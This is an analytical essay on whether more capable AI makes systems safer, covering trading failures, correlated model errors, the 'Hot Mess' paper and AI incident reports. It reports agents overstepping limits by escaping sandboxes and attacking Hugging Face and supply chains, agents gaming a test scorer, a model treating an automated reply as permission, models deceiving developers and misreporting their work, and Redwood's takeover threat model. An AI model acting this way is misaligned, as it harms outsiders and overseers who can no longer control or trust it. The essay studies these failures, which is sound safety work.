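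Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022 was closer to Knight's. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and a program began selling the rest in pieces. The program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and European share prices briefly dropped. The selling program worked, but the input was wrong and the bank's checks let too much of the order through.

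| Episode | Faulty program, setting or input | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, futures, 2010 | Yes, it started the fall | Yes, it deepened the fall |
| Flash Crash, single shares, 2010 | Minor (stub quotes) | Main cause |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Main cause | Minor |
| Treasuries, 2014 | None found | Probable main cause |
| Sterling, 2016 | None established | Probable main cause |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Main cause | Minor |

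More competent software would help most in the cases marked "main cause" in the middle column. A good coding assistant might have detected that Knight's new code reused an old flag, and a selling program that checked its input might have rejected an order for $444 billion of shares.

### Whether better models would make markets safer

Language models can now trade, so many traders may come to depend on a few similar models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied how this could affect a market.

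Researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. For each model, they estimated how much of its trading the price gap explained. They called the remainder non-corrective, because it doesn't respond to the mispricing, and measured how strongly it correlated between each pair of models. The correlation was higher for pairs with greater average capability, whether they measured capability by a knowledge and reasoning test or by users' ratings of chatbots. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

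The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would be. The remainder also includes responses to trends and to analysts' opinions, some of which may be sensible, so it isn't all error. Stronger models may also agree more merely because their answers contain less random noise.

Correlation matters because it limits how much a large number of traders can cancel out one another's mistakes. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's non-corrective trading, and ρ the average correlation between two traders. The variance of the average over N traders is made up of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

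[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero, but the second, ρσ², stays the same, so adding traders cannot reduce the variance below ρσ². Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a value of 0.010 for ρσ², which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Averaging ten such models would reduce the variance only to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if the models were independent.

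The paper's results show that correlation rises with capability, but the floor could still fall. If ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while better reasoning halves σ², for example, the floor falls from 0.3 to 0.25 times the original variance.

The researchers then placed models in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They measured the average gap between the asset's price and its true value. When the models had accurate information, the gap shrank as more of them replaced random traders. Agreement among the models helped in this case because they agreed on the right direction.

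In another version, every model read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. The price strayed further as more models took part. When all the traders were models, the average error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this market, traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for a Gemini Flash model.

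This failure partly fits both sides of the test. Each model made a mistake by trusting the comments, so a model better at judging sources would have done less harm. But the mistake moved the price so far because all the models made it together, much as a single software fault can affect a whole fleet of driverless taxis. Using several suppliers, the usual defence, may not help if capable models from different companies behave alike.

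Ross and colleagues compare the danger to the Flash Crash, which they attribute to algorithms with similar rules. The comparison fits the firms that all paused at once better than it fits the futures market, because the fund, the high-frequency traders and the arbitrageurs there followed different strategies.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a market fall about as large as the one in 2010 and added 400 language-model agents that tended to sell when prices dropped. With no attacker involved, the agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Selling into a decline can be a reasonable way for one owner to limit losses, so the extra fall is largely an interaction effect. Hard loss limits that operated outside the model removed the extra fall, as did an automatic order freeze that didn't wait for the model to respond.

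Neither simulation shows how likely a real crash is. Ross and colleagues used one asset, set its true value themselves, and made every model trader in a given population a copy of the same model. They repeated the misleading-comment experiment only three times per condition, and the comments all told the models to trade on the lower value. Real news contains disagreement, and a trader who spots a mispriced share can profit by correcting it. Three models are also too few to show that market errors grow with capability. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the agents shared a tendency to sell, and the result would depend on how much of the market such agents controlled and how many other traders were willing to buy. Both studies do show a way that better traders can make a market worse, which tests of one model at a time would not detect.

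### How well limits, kill switches and pauses work

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Their controls must block orders that would exceed preset limits on credit or capital, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with all of it by the end of November 2011.

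Knight's disaster therefore happened with the rule fully in force. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the controls and decided that they met the requirements, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other brokers. In Citigroup's case, the limits partly worked and stopped more than half of the mistaken order.

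Pre-trade limits are good at containing a faulty program because they don't depend on the program working correctly. They do much less to prevent crashes that come from programs interacting, because they apply to each firm separately and not to the firms' combined trading. In the Flash Crash, the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, which is why they could not absorb the fund's sale.

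Kill switches, which cut a program's connection to the market, also work best against a single faulty program. Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If the unwanted positions built up at a steady rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have left Knight with about a ninth of them. A manual switch depends on a person noticing the fault and being willing to stop a profitable business, so an automatic trigger is safer when losses build up this fast. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) asked for public comment on safeguards for futures markets the year after Knight's loss. Kill switches can worsen a crisis if many sound firms use them at once, as the automatic pauses did in 2010.

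A pause by the exchange is better suited to crashes caused by interaction than a pause by one firm, because it stops everyone together. When one firm pauses alone, everyone else keeps trading with one buyer fewer. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the E-mini's pause started when a chain of automatic orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. After five seconds, the exchange restarted trading with an auction like the one that opens each day, which let buyers and sellers gather before anyone traded. In Perrow's terms, the pause loosened the coupling between programs.

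The E-mini's recovery straight after the pause is the best evidence that pauses work, but it is one case, and the low price might have attracted buyers anyway. After 2010, US exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares, and later price bands that block trades too far from a recent average. The bands rule out trades at a penny, but they did not prevent the disorder of 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of their holdings. Exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times that day, and halts in the underlying shares made the funds harder to value.

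Pauses in trading can also make a fall worse. During the fall in sterling, the Chicago futures exchange paused trading while banks and other dealers kept trading the currency elsewhere. Some of them used futures prices to set their own, and they withdrew when those prices stopped. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule gave investors a reason to sell before the markets shut. It closed the markets twice in its first four days, and the regulator suspended it.

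## Random errors and consistent pursuit of the wrong outcome

Adding more trading models does not cancel out a mistake they all make. Repeated runs of a single agent have the same limit. Suppose an agent sends one refund in ten to a random wrong customer. Its owner can run it three times before paying and use the majority answer. If the runs err independently, two or more are wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), and even then they will rarely name the same wrong customer. But if the agent always reads the account number from the wrong column, all three runs agree and the money goes to the wrong person.

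A more capable agent would probably read the right column, so this consistent mistake still shrinks with capability. Greater capability does not correct a consistent wrong aim, however. Suppose training has taught a customer-service agent to close as many complaints as possible, whether or not it solves them. Repeated runs give the same result, so a vote among them confirms it, and a second copy that checks the work has the same aim. Greater skill only helps the agent close complaints faster and hide that they were not resolved.

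### How far voting helps

Voting can remove random errors almost completely. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks the solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. For each move, the team sampled answers from a language model until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

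1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, about one move in a million goes wrong, which leaves a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%.

The method works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If *p* is 0.4, requiring a four-vote lead lowers the chance of a right answer from 40% to 16%. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a test of how well models check mathematical solutions step by step, majority voting cut the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on one measure from 76% to 32%. The paper explains that voting reinforces a wrong rule if the model applies it consistently.

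Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. The weaker models may explain part of that gap, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, and voting gave no way to identify which one. As with the trading models, a larger panel would not remove these shared errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows this mathematically for votes.

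Using an AI checker from a different company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different companies are about as correlated as those of judges from the same company.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of AI models' error is random in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from an Anthropic fellowship programme that appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

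Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model many times, but this team ran the same trained model many times on the same question. It defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, each summed over all the questions. This ratio is 0 if a model gives the same answer to a question every time, and 1 if all the error is random.

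A question might have four options, of which A is correct. The Brier score, one version of the decomposition, represents each answer as a list of probabilities and adds up the squared differences.

| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A in 90% of runs, B in 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

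The model that always picks B and the model that scatters its answers are both always wrong, so they have the same total error. The scattering model's average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which gives a bias² of 1² + 3 × (⅓)² = 1.33. The squared distance between each of its answers and that average is (⅔)² + 2 × (⅓)² = 0.67.

The model in the last row picks B whenever it errs, but the measure treats 90% of its error as random because it is unpredictable whether the model will err. Under this version of the measure, if a model commits to one option in each run, its error-incoherence on a question can never be lower than its success rate. A high figure therefore doesn't mean that the wrong answers differ from one another.

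### What the experiments found

The team gave models multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software bugs to fix (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. For SWE-bench, the team recorded which of a task's automated tests the model's code passed in each run. The experiments took place in summer 2025, so the models are well behind current ones.

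In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On almost every sample, for example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected. The evidence from the safety questions is weaker than the rest because the paper shows only the multiple-choice sets with a noticeable trend.

Model size had a less consistent effect. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy MMLU questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. On the hardest questions, bias fell with size about as fast as on other questions, but variance fell much more slowly. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions.

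The team also trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended closer to that point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The team interprets this to mean that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it steadily.

Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, as theory predicts. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging *E* answers divided the variance by *E* and left the bias unchanged. For the last row of the table, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.04.

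*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports an experiment that seems at first to contradict the link between reasoning and random error. Two Qwen3 models answered the same problems with and without reasoning, and Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to a problem matched. Reasoning made matches more common in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the larger model's wrong answers matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. On average, the share of problems on which most answers were wrong fell from 37% to 14%.

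Both results can be true because Althoubi compares wrong answers only with one another, while error-incoherence also counts the variation between right and wrong answers. For example, the model in the last row of the table has a high error-incoherence even though its wrong answers always match. Going from no reasoning to some reasoning is also a different change from reasoning for longer.

Althoubi also cites work by Tan and colleagues (2025) on errors that a model repeats in all 15 runs of the same question. These errors stayed as common or became more common as models got larger. A detector that looks for disagreement between runs did worse than chance at finding them. More capable models may therefore still make some errors that repeated runs cannot reveal.

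### The argument for industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The team's argument assumes that people will give more capable AIs harder tasks, which need more reasoning and more actions. This is plausible, since users already let coding agents work for longer than they once did. The argument also relies on their finding that a larger share of error is random when AIs work for longer, which they consider their most robust result.

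The argument also depends on this random error persisting as models become more capable. The paper supports this only with mixed results on model size and two theoretical reasons. The first is that a language model is not naturally an optimiser and has to be trained to act like one. The second is that small random deviations accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them.

The argument's weakest premise is that random error on these tests corresponds to accidents, and bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question in every run probably has a misconception about chemistry, which better training would correct. The measure would count that misconception as bias, even though it isn't a goal.

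Hägele and colleagues make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. If training rewards the wrong outcome, a more capable model may pursue that outcome more accurately, and bias could make up most of the remaining error as other errors disappear. The team therefore thinks its results make research on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it, relatively more important.

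### Whether "incoherence" is the right word

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's technical sense of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, in which an incoherent agent is muddled and cannot carry out a plan. In the paper's sense, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost totally incoherent because nearly all of its error comes from variance, although it hardly ever errs. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM asks why the first model's incoherence should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals against people's interests.

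Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepts the point about the broken model but thinks we would be much better off with the nearly error-free one. If such a model did pursue a wrong goal, the goal would probably differ between copies and from moment to moment, so the bad behaviour would be less likely to add up. This hope is reasonable if the goal itself varies. But behaviour can also vary while the goal stays the same, as when an intruder tries a different way into a server on each run. A test that compares only outputs could misclassify this flexibility as confusion.

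Replying to RobertM's post, the paper's team conceded that the word had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. Sohl-Dickstein also apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy.

RobertM's objection about ability is harder to answer. In the optimiser experiment, the small models missed the target because they were not good enough to reach it, and nothing suggests that they had a different target. Their falling bias then shows growing ability, and is little evidence about whether an advanced AI would aim for the right outcome. Sohl-Dickstein replies that trends measured in small systems often extend to large ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. Trends in total error have held up well at larger scales, but the dispute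 here is over what the error consists of, which a longer trend line would not settle.

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about whether larger models are more coherent. RobertM says that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew, and that Gemma 3's errors became less incoherent in four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein says that more intelligent systems were clearly more incoherent in two of three settings. But one of the two is the optimiser experiment, and the other is a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by either intelligence or coherence. Neither closely resembles an AI agent at work. The experiments with language models are more relevant, and their results are mixed.

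Another objection, from RobertM, is that the paper basically assumes away deceptive schemers, AIs that hide their real goals. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer's behavior would count as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. This is correct once the AI acts on its goal, but during a test a successful schemer would give the answers its developers want, so there would be no bias to measure.

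### Whether longer reasoning causes random errors

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could cause both the long reasoning and the inconsistent answers. To try to rule this out, the team split the runs on each question at their median length. The longer half showed much more incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. The same was true of SWE-bench runs with more actions than usual.

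This is the paper's best answer to the problem, but it still doesn't show that length causes the scatter. A question may have a short plausible argument for only one option, but long plausible arguments for several. Longer runs would then scatter more with any model, because of how the question is built. A run may also be longer because the model's reasoning is already confused.

When the team gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning alone caused random errors, incoherence should have risen. The results support using long reasoning as a sign of inconsistent answers, but not limiting an agent's reasoning to make it safer.

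A single figure for random error also combines failures that need different remedies. One agent may lose track of an important instruction after hours of work. Another may never look for the fact it needs, as when the PocketOS agent apparently guessed what a deletion would affect. A third may have all the relevant facts and weigh them badly.

Developers could distinguish these causes of failure by rerunning failed tasks. If repeating the instruction just before the decision prevents the failure, the agent had probably lost track of the instruction. If telling the agent to check first prevents the failure, it had failed to look. Failures that persist despite both changes are more likely to come from bad judgement or a wrong aim. Reminders and compulsory checks could reduce accidents from the first two kinds of failure without a better model.

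### A larger share of a smaller total

Suppose an old model has a bias² of 6 and a variance of 4 on a set of tasks, and its successor has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 2. Error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, but random error halves and total error falls from 10 to 3. Similarly, the larger Qwen3 models answered the hardest questions more accurately, even as a larger share of their remaining error became random. Accidents per task can therefore fall while the random share of error grows.

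Random errors also give people more chances to prevent harm. A second run will often disagree with the first, which gives the owner a reason to look more closely, so a smaller share of errors goes uncaught. This works only before the agent acts. Hägele and colleagues point out that combining several attempts may be impractical when actions are irreversible. For example, if one attempt deletes a database, later attempts can't reverse the deletion. An owner can still have three copies of the agent propose a command and run it only if they agree, though this takes roughly three times as much computation.

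Neither the total error nor the random share measures how much harm each failure does. An agent might do its job properly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and send its employer's customer records to a competitor in the remaining run. If these are treated as the two possible answers, the Brier version gives a total error of 0.002 and an error-incoherence of 99.9%. An agent whose one failure in 1,000 is a misspelt file name gets the same scores.

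## Harms that grow with capability

Any agent can misspell a file name, but only a skilled one can break into another company's computers. For harms that take skill, the expected harm per task breaks down differently from harm caused by errors:

harm per task = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × average loss

Greater skill makes a harmful attempt more likely to succeed. The harm therefore grows with capability unless skill also reduces the number of attempts, or the loss from each success, by enough to outweigh the higher success rate.

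### Misuse that needs expert help

When someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, the system's skill matters most if that person lacks the expertise to do it alone. For example, a thief may want to break into a bank's computers but be unable to write the software to do it. The system's skill hardly matters if the person could have managed without it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how much of this expertise models can supply. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The models also helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that they once could not have done.

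Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a harder test, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford more than twice as many successful runs.

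The test does not show that these models could break into any company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Safeguards have improved. AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, though they could still bypass the protections of every system they tested.

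Under the fixed-autonomy test, this kind of misuse does more harm as the system becomes more skilled, if the user's aim, the safeguards and the victim's defences stay the same. In practice, defences also change, and total harm could still fall if defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first.

### Redwood's three reasons

An AI may also cause harm that no user wanted. Redwood Research gives three reasons why the risk from misaligned AIs rises with capability.

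One harm that grows with capability is serious misalignment, by which Redwood means an AI that strategically deceives its developers and works against them, without their detecting this or training it away. Redwood expects more capable AIs to do more of their reasoning in a form that developers cannot read, and to get more of their ability from reinforcement learning on long tasks, a kind of training that rewards results. It thinks both make misalignment more likely, though it admits that the balance between readable and unreadable reasoning in future systems is not obvious.

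Harm, including accidental harm, can also grow because people give more capable AIs more work and wider permissions, and check them less. This increase comes from the autonomy people grant, not from what the systems can do.

Harms also grow because a more capable AI can do more with the access it has. It could sabotage computer security slowly enough to go unnoticed, and it would have a better chance of escaping its developer's control. After escaping, it could take over the world only by outcompeting humans, which would require great capability even if its developer had been completely reckless.

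The fixed-autonomy test counts only increases in the likelihood of misalignment and in AIs' ability to act on it. For an AI that triples the speed of AI research, with no special precautions against misalignment, Redwood guesses that the risk is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The guess rises to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AIs just capable enough to automate the research fully. These guesses also include the effect of wider permissions, because Redwood assumes that the AIs have the access it thinks developers would most likely give them. How much of the hundredfold increase would remain with fixed permissions is unknown. Redwood expects misalignment to become plausible well before AIs have the ability and access to make it very dangerous, which suggests that much of the later increase comes from ability and access.

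### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its technical report, says the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and shared discoveries on an improvised message board.

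Two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated at OpenAI for six days and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the damage, so they did not check OpenAI's account of either.

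The agents needed skill to break in, because they had to find and combine weaknesses that nobody had known about. Less capable agents would have stayed in their sandboxes. But most of the agents that broke in already had the answers they needed and wrongly assumed that the scorer would reject those answers as cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so days of attacks did not raise the agents' scores. Agents that understood the test better would have had less reason to attack.

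The agents might also have cheated less if they had been able to solve more of the tasks honestly, because they would have had less need to look elsewhere for answers. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. This benefit of greater capability may not last, because developers need harder tests for better models, and some ExploitGym tasks may have no known solution.

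OpenAI later found that running a model with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff had noticed in late May that agents were using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how serious this was.

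OpenAI is not the only company with such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

### AISI's comparison of three models

AISI tested in simulation whether OpenAI's models would attack outsiders. It announced the result in September 2026 under the title *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install. Nobody had requested the attacks, and they were outside the limits of the assigned security exercise.

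Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in the same simulation, GPT-5.5 completed a supply chain attack in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. The rate rose with each more capable model, as expected of a harm that grows with capability.

The figures combine a model's willingness to attempt an attack with its ability to complete it. A model that attempts an attack in every run and succeeds in 29% of them would get the same score as one that attempts it in 29% of runs and always succeeds. But AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged more often in unsanctioned activity in general, including deceiving developers with fake identities, so the increase probably does not come only from completing more of the attacks it started.

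GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, an improvement on its predecessors, which never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed local systems, the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

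AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI designed to block such attacks, so the rates do not apply to the public product. According to AISI, the main limitation is that signs of a simulation may have changed the model's behavior.

### Why overreach is hard to classify

Overreach often takes both poor judgement and skill. Suppose a security setting stops an agent from installing an update, so the agent disables the setting. An agent with poor judgement is more likely to try this, and its chance of succeeding rises with its skill.

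In a hypothetical example, an old agent tries to get past a restriction in 20% of the tasks where it meets one, and 10% of those attempts succeed, so it gets past the restriction in 2% of these tasks. A new agent has better judgement and tries in only 5% of them, but 80% of its attempts succeed, so it gets past the restriction in 4%. If each success does the same damage, expected harm doubles even though the new agent tries a quarter as often. The new agent would have to try in fewer than 2.5% of these tasks to do less expected harm than the old one.

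The fixed-autonomy test therefore gives no general answer for overreach, because the result depends on how difficult the forbidden step is. An agent that already has permission to delete a database needs almost no skill to delete it, so only its judgement matters, and the harm shrinks if judgement improves. When the forbidden step is difficult, as at Hugging Face, a weak agent does little harm however bad its judgement is, and greater skill is likely to increase the harm at first.

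An agent can overreach and do serious damage in pursuit of an ordinary test score, without aiming to harm anyone. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account concluded that the agent was mapping out what it could do, somewhat cautiously, and was not trying to break things.

### Misconfigured tests

Human error and machine skill can also cause harm together. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

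If the misconfiguration stays fixed, the harm seems to grow with the agent's skill, because a weak agent would have reached the internet but failed to break into anything. However, Claude Opus 4.7 acted partly on a factual mistake, and that part of the harm should shrink with capability. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the session with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

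Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran the session with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Since better information mostly didn't help, a version that was better at recognising real systems might have done just as much damage. Anthropic calls this willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task "recklessness".

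The fixed-autonomy test varies only the system's skill, so it cannot show how much the human error was to blame. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The agent's skill affects how much harm a misconfigured test can cause, but not how often people misconfigure tests.

Incomplete instructions create a similar problem. In a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran with seven models over 122 runs, some agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explicitly explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause. Most employers would expect a human security tester to realise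 that strangers' computers were off limits, so the agents' judgement was also at fault. The fixed-autonomy test does not determine how much an agent should work out for itself.

### Whether better judgement comes with skill

One counterargument is that a more capable agent should also better understand what its user would object to. If so, overreach is another kind of mistake and should become rarer as agents improve.

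Some developers' measurements support this. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised limits when a task was difficult or impossible. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without additional safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, during browsing and office work. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that newer models took severely harmful actions less often.

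| Measurement | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded its limits in OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol, 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |
| Took a severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation | Claude Mythos 5, about 80% | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30% |
| Completed an unrequested attack in AISI's simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% |

The same two OpenAI models appear in the first and last rows, with opposite results. OpenAI based its test on an incident it had already studied, and had begun training models against the behaviour that led to it. GPT-6 Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of overreach without learning a general rule. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the less favourable independent findings. OpenAI did describe them in its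 system card, the safety document it publishes with a model.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it expects no real damage. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Their rates of harmful action there may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave in real systems.

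GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a more capable model with worse judgement. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised task without checking first. OpenAI has not published the rates of these behaviours, so the size of the decline is unknown.

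Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* suggests why more capable agents might also overreach more. The model was better at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the work is done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. An agent can treat a security restriction as one more obstacle, so training that rewards persistence may also teach it to get around restrictions.

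Greater skill does not have to lead to overreach. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model and use further training to reward the right behaviour. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced its models' tendency to misread evidence in favour of continuing a task. Such training can improve judgement, but the improvement comes from what developers choose to reward, not automatically from greater capability.

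An agent can also understand a limit without respecting it. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that using a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", but still favoured going ahead because it served the goal. Greater understanding would have changed little, because the agent already knew it was doing something wrong. Other agents saw what was happening on the message board and refused to take part.

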